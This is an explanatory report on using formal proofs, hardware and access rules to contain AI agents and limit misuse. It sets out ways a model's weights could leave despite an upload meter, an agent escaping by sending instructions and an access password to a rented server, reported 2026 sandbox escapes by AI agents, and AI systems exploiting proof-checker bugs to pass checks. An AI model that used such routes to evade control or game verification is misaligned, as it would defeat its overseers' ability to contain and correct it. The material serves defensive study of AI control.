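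WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted code, isolates that code inside a single program. The code can refer to memory only by its distance from the start of an assigned block. In the common 32-bit version, that distance is the sum of two numbers, each below 2³², so it is always below 2³³. If the host reserves slightly more than 2³³ bytes and makes the unused part inaccessible, the code cannot reach any memory outside its block. This argument is short, but it assumes that the compiler translates every access correctly. A proof for a real sandbox would have to cover the compiler and every function the host lets the code call.

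### A chip's design and the chip itself

All these results assume that the processor works. Engineers can prove that its circuit design is correct, as they do with *Granite*. But a proof checker can't check the physical chip, which might differ from the design because the factory made a mistake or someone altered the chip before delivery.

Assurance about manufactured chips comes from tests, inspections and control of the supply chain. If inspectors take apart 300 randomly chosen chips from a large batch and find none altered, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the batch is altered. This sampling works for widespread faults, but it would probably miss a single altered chip sent to one customer.

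A correctly made chip can also fail in use. Heiser mentions radiation, overclocking and Rowhammer, in which a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. An agent can't cause radiation, but it might be able to cause Rowhammer with ordinary software and so break the assumption that the hardware works.

### One-way links, cut-offs and usage rules

Some physical devices are simple enough that their main property hardly needs a computer-checked proof. A data diode, for example, carries data in only one direction. It is often an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so it cannot send data back along the fibre.

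A diode pointing into the computer that holds a model would keep both the weights and the model's answers from leaving. One pointing outwards can carry an agent's activity log to an archive without letting the agent read the archive. Ordinary internet connections rely on acknowledgements from the receiver, so a diode needs software that sends data without them, and the sender can't tell whether any data was lost. seL4 has the same problem in software. A sender that waits for its receiver learns something about the receiver, so Murray, Matichuk and colleagues allow only messages sent without waiting when the policy between two partitions is one-way.

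A relay can cut an agent's power or disconnect its network cable. Disconnecting the cable leaves the agent running, so its operators can examine what it was doing, but cutting the power also stops any harm it is doing locally.

Rules about how people use a chip are further from practice. The experts in Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth in importance. This specialised hardware would protect the weights against theft or misuse, but they describe it as still to be designed and built. Another idea is an AI chip that counts its operations and stops at a set limit until it receives a new signed licence. Engineers could probably prove that the counter works, but the count would be the same whether a toxicology student or a poisoner asked the question.

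| Mechanism | What it could guarantee | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Data flows one way along this link | On sale |
| Relay or circuit breaker | Power or a network link stops | In everyday use |
| Encrypted virtual machine | The host can't read the guest's memory | On sale, with proofs about a model of AMD's system |
| Processor with cache-clearing instructions | One program's cache use doesn't affect another's timing | Research prototype |
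| Secure weight module | The weights can't leave the module | Proposed |
| AI chip with usage licences | The chip stops without permission | Proposed |

### A limit on uploads

A limit on outgoing data is a more modest rule that engineers could enforce with existing parts. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and every message leaving the building passes through a meter. The meter counts the bytes sent each day and forwards a message only if the total stays at or below 1 gigabyte. As with the running total of payments, nobody can then exceed the daily limit. If *W* is the amount to copy and *L* is the daily limit, then

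*days needed* ≥ *W* / *L* = 1,000 GB / 1 GB per day = 1,000 days

The meter could be one of the small components that seL4 isolates, with a policy that makes it the agent's only route to the network. Its clock has to be part of the trusted base, because an agent that could move the date forward would get a new allowance each time it did so.

The arithmetic also assumes that there is no second channel and that a copy has to be a terabyte. Changing either assumption can reduce the time enormously:

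| What changes | Data to send | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days |
| Compression saves 30% | 700 GB | 700 days |
| Each weight takes 4 bits instead of 16 | 250 GB | 250 days |
| A 20 GB model imitates the original well enough | 20 GB | 20 days |
| The thief already has an earlier version and needs only 1 GB of changes | 1 GB | 1 day |
| Ten links each have their own 1 GB limit | 1,000 GB | 100 days |
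| There is an unmetered link of 10 gigabits per second | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes |

Compression to 4 bits loses some accuracy, but a thief may not mind. An outsider could also train the 20 GB model outside the building, using answers that the original model sends to customers, all of which the meter allows. A proof about the meter can't rule this out, because whether an imitation is good enough depends on what the thief wants it for.

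The limit must also allow legitimate use. A gigabyte holds roughly 170 million words, which is plenty for a small research team, but a public chatbot that sends 10,000 words a day to each of a million users needs about 60 gigabytes a day. At that limit, an attacker who used the whole allowance could copy the weights in 17 days.

Even so, the limit is useful against both misuse and loss of control. A human thief and a model trying to copy itself have to move the same weights over the same connection, and the meter counts bytes regardless of who sends them or why. Blocking that transfer prevents someone from misusing a stolen model without its filters, and prevents a copy from running where its operators can't shut it down.

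However, an agent may be able to escape without copying its weights. It could send a few megabytes of instructions and memory to a rented server, along with a password that lets the server use the original model over the internet. The operators could stop that copy by cancelling the password, if they noticed it. A poisoner needs even less data, since a 10-kilobyte recipe takes up a hundred-thousandth of one day's allowance.

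## Checking the assumptions behind a containment proof

If someone added an unmetered link, the proof about the upload meter would still be valid, but it would no longer protect the weights. Moon and Varshney list three ways their verified agent framework could fail in use, and the proof checker detects only one of them, a proof that doesn't go through. It can't detect an effect that bypasses the modelled interface, or a rule that fails to capture what people wanted. People have to look for those failures in other ways, depending on where the failure lies.

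| Where the failure lies | Example for the payments agent | A check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rule omits "unused", so one approval covers ten payments | Break the code on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds |
| Gap between model and running code | The layer approves £50, but the bank's software reads £5,000 | Run the real program on strange inputs and compare the results with the model |
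| Trusted base | The proof checker accepts a false theorem, or the operating system has a flaw | Give the checker false statements, and check the proof again with different software |
| Configuration | An operator leaves the agent an ordinary internet connection | Try forbidden actions from inside the system before the agent starts |

A proof depends on all of these, so strictly speaking they all belong to its trusted base. In the table, "trusted base" means only the underlying tools and systems.

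### Where researchers found the bugs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols (the rules by which the computers reach agreement), although they spent more than eight months looking there.

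Eleven of the bugs involved the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. In one case, code generated from a verified program ran out of memory because the proof didn't model its memory use. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and none of these eleven bugs.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. Their tool wrote random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. CompCert, the only verified compiler in the group, also had bugs, but in different parts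 of the compiler.

| Where the bugs lay | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified core | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code around it | 11 | 6 |
| Specification or machine model | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | Not tested |

The CompCert column leaves out a few crashes. Yang and colleagues found errors in the optimising stage of every other compiler they tested, but found none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer responded to their reports by extending the proof to cover more of the previously unverified code.

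Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because those systems are much larger and have many more users. The location of the bugs is better evidence that verification works. A verified component can break a proved property only if its programmers make a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or the tools hides it.

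The pattern holds for software written by AI. Ten AI agents used the language Lean to write and prove lean-zip, a file compression program. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher removed the theorems so that the Claude agent testing the code wouldn't know it was verified, and ran the code about 105 million times on generated inputs. The tests found no memory faults in the verified code. They did find a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files, and a memory fault in the software that runs every Lean program.

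### Breaking the code on purpose

Fonseca and colleagues found two specification bugs, one of them in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code ensured that the servers acted on it only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, but an application that relied on the protection could have failed without any warning from the verifier.

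The same test works on the payments layer. An engineer deletes the line that records an approval's serial number as used, then runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the rule doesn't forbid using an approval twice. Choosing changes by hand requires guessing what the rule might not cover, so Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes random changes. The tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find the right change in three IronFleet functions, respectively, so a reviewer who tries only 20 random changes could easily miss such a gap.

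They also tested IronFleet's specification separately from its code, and proved that the specification wrongly allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation. For the payments layer, an engineer could similarly try to prove that the specification allows two payments from one approval.

The other specification bug, in a client program for Chapar, was a check that could never fail. The program was supposed to check that a photo was available whenever the post announcing it was, but it checked only that the post wasn't empty, after already finding that it said "Uploaded". A vacuous rule, one that never applies, is just as useless. For example, if the payments layer can never pay more than £100, the rule about large payments is true but doesn't protect anything. Moon and Varshney, whose document agent had a vacuous rule about tool calls, therefore propose checking that each rule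 can apply to something.

### Specifications written by AI

Language models now write many specifications, often after reading the code that the specification is meant to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when that code is wrong. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs, 903 of them incorrect, for 500 programming-contest problems. They gave the models a problem in plain language and a program, without saying whether the program was correct.

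An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification. Some incorrect programs passed against the models' specifications, either because the specifications were too weak to expose the mistake or because they described what the faulty program did. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this. A model that reasoned about the program in ordinary language was better at predicting whether the code met its requirements.

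*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a weak specification. A program swaps the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A", and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification that required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so turning every "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it. For any other input, the specification allowed any result. The verifier accepted both this specification and an empty one.

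When researchers deliberately altered the program, verification failed for 36% of the altered versions with the weak specification and 94% with an exact one. It also failed for 9% with the empty specification, because the verifier couldn't complete an unrelated check on one altered version. A failed proof therefore doesn't always mean that the specification caught the fault, so someone has to check why it failed.

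Having another AI system review the specification helps only if it makes different mistakes from the system that wrote it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software written by AI agents, warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into both its code and its tests. In that project, a human checked the specifications against published standards. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) found that independent reviewers who had to produce concrete counterexamples caught faults that the original agents' tests had missed. But it also acknowledges that using different proof checkers limits shared errors in proofs, and that there is no comparable safeguard for specifications and reviews.

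*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) suggests turning likely misunderstandings into small tests for the user. A manager who can't read a formal rule can still answer the question "May the agent use this approval again tomorrow?"

### When the running program differs from the model

CompCert's two model bugs came from its description of a processor. The description left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler produced an instruction containing −44,432 in a 16-bit field whose lowest possible value was −32,768. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject such instructions, and it did.

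Researchers have since found a similar fault in a much more detailed model, the standard mathematical model of the RISC-V processor. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that work on the xv6 operating system uncovered this bug, along with 11 in xv6 itself and one in a tool that translates the RISC-V model for use in Lean.

Another bug in Verdi shows how this kind of gap could let an agent make an unchecked payment. Verdi's server used line breaks to separate commands but also allowed them inside a user's data, so it could read one request as several. If the payments layer had this fault when it read the agent's requests, the rule would still hold, because the proof covers every typed action that could result. But the rule could fail if the bank's software had the same fault. Suppose the layer approves £50 for a payee whose name contains a line break and a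 second instruction. If the bank's software reads that text as two payments, the layer has checked only one of them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* recommends testing any two trusted components against each other if they read the same text.

Sometimes the verified program isn't the one that runs. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an AI system was given the main specifications and a trusted library, and wrote proofs for the portable version of the code. The proofs don't cover the faster versions that use special processor instructions, so an operator has to check which version the computer selects. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which studies AI-written repairs to real software, assumes that the verified code matches the code that runs, and tests this with ordinary runs, random inputs and reviewers who try to find mismatches.

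### When the tools or the operating system are wrong

A bug in IronFleet's build tool made it report success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood, whenever the underlying prover crashed. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the tools with statements that should fail verification, on the same machine that builds the final program.

Lean can also list the assumptions behind a theorem. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), this list exposed an AI-written proof that compiled even though part of it was missing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short bogus proof that exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled version. The list showed that this proof relied on the compiler, which a valid proof of the theorem wouldn't need to do.

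In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of numbers, passed even these checks. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof and listed no assumptions, and that a separately written checker accepted it too. Lean's developers had a fix ready the day after someone traced the bug, but existing proofs need rechecking with the corrected version. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that later versions of Lean fixed four more faults of this kind, which AI systems had helped to find.

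Bugs in a proof checker matter most when whoever writes a proof wants it to pass whether or not it is valid. If an AI system may rewrite itself only when it supplies a proof, a bug in the checker could let it get around this restriction, and the system would have a reason to search for one.

The operating system underneath needs separate attention because no check on the proof will reveal its flaws. Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Operators can install fixes quickly and add another barrier around the system, such as a separate computer with few connections.

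### The agent incidents of 2026

Configuration is usually the easiest of the four to check. Before an evaluation starts, a script with the agent's permissions can try to reach an outside server that the team controls. If anything arrives, the team doesn't start the agent. This tests the actual configuration, but only along the routes the script tries.

The incidents of 2026 had different causes:

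- **OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.** This was mainly a failure of the trusted base, because, as Gold (2026) reports in *What went wrong*, the agents got out through an unknown flaw in third-party software.
- **Anthropic's evaluations.** This was a failure of configuration, which ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* traces to a miscommunication that gave models internet access by accident.
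- **The filter bypass of 20 September.** Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent got past a filter on internet access during training, which suggests a gap between what people meant to block and what the filter covered.

The script would probably have caught Anthropic's mistake in minutes, but it wouldn't have found a flaw that nobody knew about.

A verified boundary might have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face if it had stood outside the faulty software and allowed connections only to a short list of addresses. It would still have had to let some traffic through, because OpenAI had granted limited network access for installing software. Containment also mattered more than usual in this evaluation. IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* quotes OpenAI as saying that it ran the test without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber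 activity, to measure the models' full abilities. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such a test belongs on a system with no internet connection.

The same short list could have stopped the agent in September if effect exclusivity held and every connection passed through the boundary. In Anthropic's case, if operators could change the internet access setting, a verified boundary would have correctly allowed the connections. A permanent rule against outside connections would have helped, but only if the evaluation ran inside the boundary that enforced it.

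*“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, late November 2026) sorts the year's headlines by cause. It covers the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, a controlled study by Anthropic, and a case involving the coding tool Cursor, which Miner calls a "host-trust handoff". A boundary proof can easily miss a failure of that general kind. For example, an agent may write a file it is allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the boundary may later run it. Engineers can look for such routes by listing every file the agent may change and every program that reads it.

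## Verifying access rules and the software attackers would target

Proofs can reduce misuse without defining uplift. One way is to replace "no misuse," which depends on intent that software can't detect, with a rule it can check, such as whether the user's account is on an approved list. Another is to verify the software that an attacker would try to break into, so that help from an AI system is less useful to the attacker.

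### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name.

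A checkable version of this restriction could be:

> The system connects an account to the advanced cyber version of Astra only if the account is on the approved list, is not suspended, and has signed in with a registered hardware key.

The last condition resembles one in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which required individual accounts in the programme to adopt hardware security keys from 1 September. A program can check all three conditions from its records, so engineers could prove the rule in the same way as the one about payments over £100. Neither announcement claims such a proof.

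A rule worded as "only approved accounts get advanced cyber help" would be impossible to prove, because everyone else uses the same model with stronger safeguards that depend on interpreting what a request means. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds other filters, but an unapproved user may still sometimes get an answer.

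An access rule has more effect when the dangerous ability is in a separate model, because whether a request is completed then depends mostly on which model the account can reach. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less often, and it completed 95.0% of the company's advanced cyber test requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access.

### Enforcing the rule with Cedar

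Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing access rules separately from the application that uses them. Each policy either permits or forbids something. The Astra rule needs one policy that permits accounts on the approved list, one that forbids suspended accounts, and one that forbids sessions without a hardware key.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lean model of Cedar and several theorems about how it reaches decisions. Cedar refuses a request if no permit policy applies. It also refuses if any forbid policy applies, even if a permit policy also applies. The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision.

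| Account | Permit policy applies | Forbid policy applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, active, with key | Yes | No | Allow |
| Approved but suspended | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Approved, without key | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Not on the list | No | No | Refuse |

The theorems don't show that an administrator wrote the right policies. Suppose one misspells "suspended" as "suspnded" in a policy meant to block suspended accounts. Accounts have no field with that name, so the policy causes an error, and Cedar ignores policies that cause errors. A suspended tester would keep their access. Every theorem would still be true, because the misspelled policy never applies.

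Cedar includes a validator that checks policies against a list of the fields that exist, to catch such mistakes before anyone uses the policies. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a policy the validator accepts never causes this kind of error, as long as requests have the declared form. They found four bugs in the validator while modelling it and working on the proof.

Administrators can also check changes to their policies. Cedar translates the old and new versions into logic, and a solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. If there is none, nobody has gained or lost access. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, explains that the designers kept the language simple enough for this analysis to be exact.

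The program that makes Cedar's real decisions has 15,693 lines of Rust. The Lean model has 1,673 lines, and its proofs have 5,714. Nobody has proved that the program matches the model. Disselkoen and colleagues instead compare the two on millions of random inputs, much as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. These and other random tests found 21 bugs. The team considered proving the Rust code directly but judged that the available tools weren't yet capable enough. A company that used Cedar for the Astra rule would therefore have a proof about the design and strong test evidence about the running code.

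### A vetted person who is not honest

Suppose Dana protects an electricity company's computers and has an approved account. She might use Astra to find and fix flaws in her employer's systems, or a criminal gang might be paying her to find flaws it can exploit. Her account, key and approval record are identical in both cases, so the access system makes the same decision. The proof of the rule covers both cases and can't distinguish them.

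The length of the list therefore matters as well as its enforcement. Suppose vetting lets through one dishonest person in every 1,000 (an invented figure). The chance of admitting at least one dishonest person is then about 5% with 50 testers and over 99% with 5,000 users. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak.

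Besides keeping the list, OpenAI monitors use, restricts what approved users may do, and requires legal attestations. These measures might catch or deter Dana, but they depend on judging her behaviour, so the proof of the access rule doesn't cover them. The rule also doesn't address loss of control, because an honest defender's agent could go beyond the systems it has permission to test.

### Screening DNA orders

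Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence, and some of those companies screen orders for hazards. Here "no misuse" can become a rule about the order of events:

> The machine starts making a sequence only after the screening database has cleared it or confirmed that the customer has a valid exemption for it.

SecureDNA, launched in late 2022, aims to screen DNA synthesis orders while keeping both the orders and its list of hazards secret. The DNA synthesis company's computer disguises the order and sends it to several servers, each of which applies its share of a secret key. The database then compares the result with hazards transformed in the same way. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), each machine also has a certificate, which accompanies every screening request.

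Cryptographers had already proved that SecureDNA's central calculation was secure. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined the messages around it. The written descriptions lacked the necessary detail, so the researchers worked out the protocols partly from about 64,000 lines of source code. They then used a tool that finds all the essentially different ways a protocol can run when an attacker controls the network.

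They found that the sign-in procedure identified only the servers, when it should also have identified the machines contacting them. Because the servers couldn't be sure which machine was contacting them, the limits on how many queries each machine could make were weaker. The database's answers also weren't cryptographically linked to the orders they concerned, although the existing software prevented attackers from exploiting this.

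Sherman and colleagues rated the practical risk from the sign-in fault as low. SecureDNA's team told them that it relies mainly on monitoring to detect suspicious queries, but still adopted the researchers' corrected sign-in procedure in version 1.1.0. The faults lay outside the part that earlier proofs covered, as they did in the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues tested.

A perfect protocol would still approve any dangerous sequence missing from the database. It would also accept an exemption from a scientist whom a biosafety officer had wrongly trusted, much as the Astra rule would accept Dana. It can't constrain a company that doesn't screen or a machine's owner who ignores the result. When Sherman and colleagues wrote, they knew of no law requiring screening.

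### DARPA's drone and helicopter

Access rules apply only to people who use the controlled service, but verified software can resist attackers wherever they get help. Suppose a proof shows that a drone ignores every command without valid credentials. If the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker who has no credentials and can only send commands will fail with or without AI, so AI provides no uplift. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require modeling the attacker's skill.

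DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes work on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. A "red team" of professional hackers had six weeks for each assessment, with full access to the source code and design documents. They had to attack remotely, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

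| Stage | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Source code and documents | Serious flaws in every vehicle, and control of the quadcopter in flight |
| Quadcopter after the first phase | The same | No successful attack |
| Both aircraft after the second phase | Also full control of one compartment | The camera software failed, but the attackers couldn't leave the compartment or disrupt the flight |
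| Helicopter after the third phase | Malware from a maintenance worker or hidden in a camera | The helicopter stayed in its permitted area |

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) adds that the red team repeated the compartment attack on the helicopter with two test pilots on board. The attack failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

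The researchers proved only some properties of the rebuilt quadcopter's software. It had about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance" code, much of it in a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. They proved that the quadcopter discards messages that are malformed or lack valid credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. A jammer could still stop messages from arriving. In the second phase, the seL4 kernel isolated the camera software from the flight-critical code.

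AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics, put DARPA's investment at $50 million to $80 million over four and a half years, with more than 100 people involved. The money also paid for new tools and work on other vehicles, so protecting one drone accounted for only part of it.

The tests excluded physical access and hardware faults, so they don't justify DARPA's current claim that mathematical proof "implies someone cannot hack it". Fisher and colleagues are more careful, warning that the results apply only if the assumptions hold and that the guarantees may be weaker than users need. The compartment test is still impressive evidence, because the attackers started with access that they would normally have had to gain themselves.

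### Proofs written by AI

Few organisations can afford a programme like HACMS, and even small components have needed long proofs. Fisher and colleagues collected these figures:

| Component | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| RockSalt, a checker for sandboxed code | 100 lines of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 person-years |
| SHA-256 and HMAC, cryptographic functions | 407 lines of code, 14,400 of proof | Not given |
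| certiKOS, a hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year |
| CompCert, a compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 person-years |

ARIA is testing whether AI can do much of this work. Its £20 million call is for three to six teams, which would each receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. The programme that Ammann directs asks them to build security-critical components ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties and clearly stated assumptions. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks what they produce. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post about the funding, explains that the short cycles let teams adjust their ambitions as AI improves.

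Ammann's programme is also funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Their results should show more about real software than existing benchmarks do.

AI systems already do very well on those benchmarks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested models on 423 specifications in Lean, asking for a program and a proof that the program met the specification for each. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them, with up to 50 calls to the model per task and a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library.

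Yao concludes that the field needs harder tests drawn from modern code. The benchmark also supplies the specification, which developers on a real project have to write themselves. The work on the xv6 teaching system shows that AI agents can go beyond isolated exercises, but a 95% success rate on benchmark tasks doesn't mean that AI could verify 95% of an operating system, because the parts of a real system depend on one another and their proofs have to fit together.

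### Old code and changing specifications

Most software that attackers target was written without proofs in mind. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because engineers must first work out what it should do by reading the code and its documentation. Yet DARPA writes that its tools can secure "nearly all existing and future [US Department of Defense] systems."

The two positions are compatible if "secure" means putting old code in a verified compartment, as HACMS did with the camera software. Fisher and colleagues compare this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. The compartment protects everything outside it, but an attacker who takes over a hospital's old power-control program can still use that program to cut power to intensive care.

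A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data. A verified parser can protect the old program itself from some attacks by rejecting malformed data before the old code receives it. DARPA attributes roughly 80% of the software vulnerabilities in a major public catalogue to parsing. The same parser can serve every program that reads a given file format, so those programs share the benefit of a single verification effort.

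Writing specifications remains laborious even if AI makes proofs easy to produce. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the seL4 kernel took more work than the CompCert compiler partly because a kernel's correct behaviour is harder to describe. A compiler's specification can require the compiled program to behave like the original, but a kernel has no comparable original. To specify the hospital's program, someone would have to decide which wards keep power in every combination of faults.

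Engineers also have to rewrite proofs whenever the code or specification changes, according to a Defense and Munitions article on a DARPA project to make proof tools easier to use. AI could do much of this rewriting, but if an update changes what the program should do, people still have to approve the new specification.

DARPA has also not yet established how much time, money and expertise it takes to adopt these methods. Its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about two years that will measure this on military systems already in use.

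### When attackers have the same AI

Attackers can use AI to look for flaws too. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers think limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. This is a reason not to rely on access rules alone.

Defenders reply that they can use AI to fix flaws first. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to prepare patches for 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review in which European cyber agencies used AI models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine.

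These results are a good reason to fix old software before trying to prove it correct. But a 95% confirmation rate means only that most reports were right. It doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed.

Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and defenders fix 95. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each of the other five, the chance of finding at least one is 41%. If better AI doubles the attacker's chance for each flaw to 20%, the chance of finding at least one rises to 67%. With a proof that rules out all such flaws, the chance is zero in both cases, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

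An attacker blocked by a verified component could still exploit an unverified program, a stolen password or a false assumption in the proof. Verifying one component may therefore add little protection to a hospital whose other systems remain easy to enter. It helps more when every remote attack has to pass through that component, as with the quadcopter's message check.

### Harms with no software target

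When someone uses an AI system to deceive a voter or frighten a relative, the target is a person rather than software. Verified software could confirm who sent a message, but people can also be persuaded by a message from someone they know, and there is no equivalent of the quadcopter's message check for beliefs.

In biology, hardened software can protect a laboratory's computers, and screening DNA orders can control one route to dangerous material. Such screening would not stop a poisoner who buys a chemical. A rule covering chemicals would have to govern the sale, for example by requiring the seller's software to confirm a licence before releasing the goods. Engineers could verify that software, but the proof would show only that the buyer had a licence, not what they planned to do with the chemical.

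## Guaranteed-safe AI: proving limits on a general agent's effects

A containment layer checks each action an agent requests, but it doesn't predict the action's effects. A rule that lets the hospital's agent move power between wards also lets it cut power to intensive care. To block only that action, the software would need data on how much power each ward uses and how much the generator can supply, and a way to predict what happens if the wards need more.

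Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this kind of check for AI systems in general. Their framework has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

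The certificate can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't predict an effect exactly, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

### One action at the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is software that lets an AI system act only when the verifier can certify the proposed action. Suppose a storm cuts off the hospital's mains supply, and the hospital switches to a generator. The specification (with invented numbers, like the rest of this example) is:

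> In the next hour, the chance that intensive care loses power is at most one in a million.

The engineers' world model contains four statements:

- If the total load stays at or below 500 kilowatts (kW), the chance that the generator and its backup battery both fail within the hour is at most one in a million.
- Above 500 kW, both may cut out.
- Intensive care uses between 80 and 120 kW.
- The rest of the hospital uses between 250 and 330 kW.

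The agent proposes running a scanner that uses up to 60 kW. The verifier adds up the worst case:

120 + 330 + 60 = 510 kW

This is over the limit, so the verifier can't certify the plan and the gatekeeper refuses it. The agent then proposes locking off the laundry first, which lowers the maximum for the rest of the hospital to 310 kW. The worst case is now 490 kW, so the verifier can prove from the model that the plan meets the one-in-a-million limit, and the gatekeeper allows it.

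The first plan would probably have been safe too. If demand had been in the middle of each range, the load would have been only 450 kW. Like the checker that accepts only bounded loops, a gatekeeper rejects some harmless proposals because it can't prove them harmless.

The calculation doesn't depend on why the agent asks to turn the scanner on. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands how the AI system works inside. The guarantee does require effect exclusivity, because an agent that can reach the switches by another route can operate them without asking permission.

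### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows the lowest and highest grades for each component, and one in between.

| Component | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data and design | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
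| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit, with a proof short enough for people to read |

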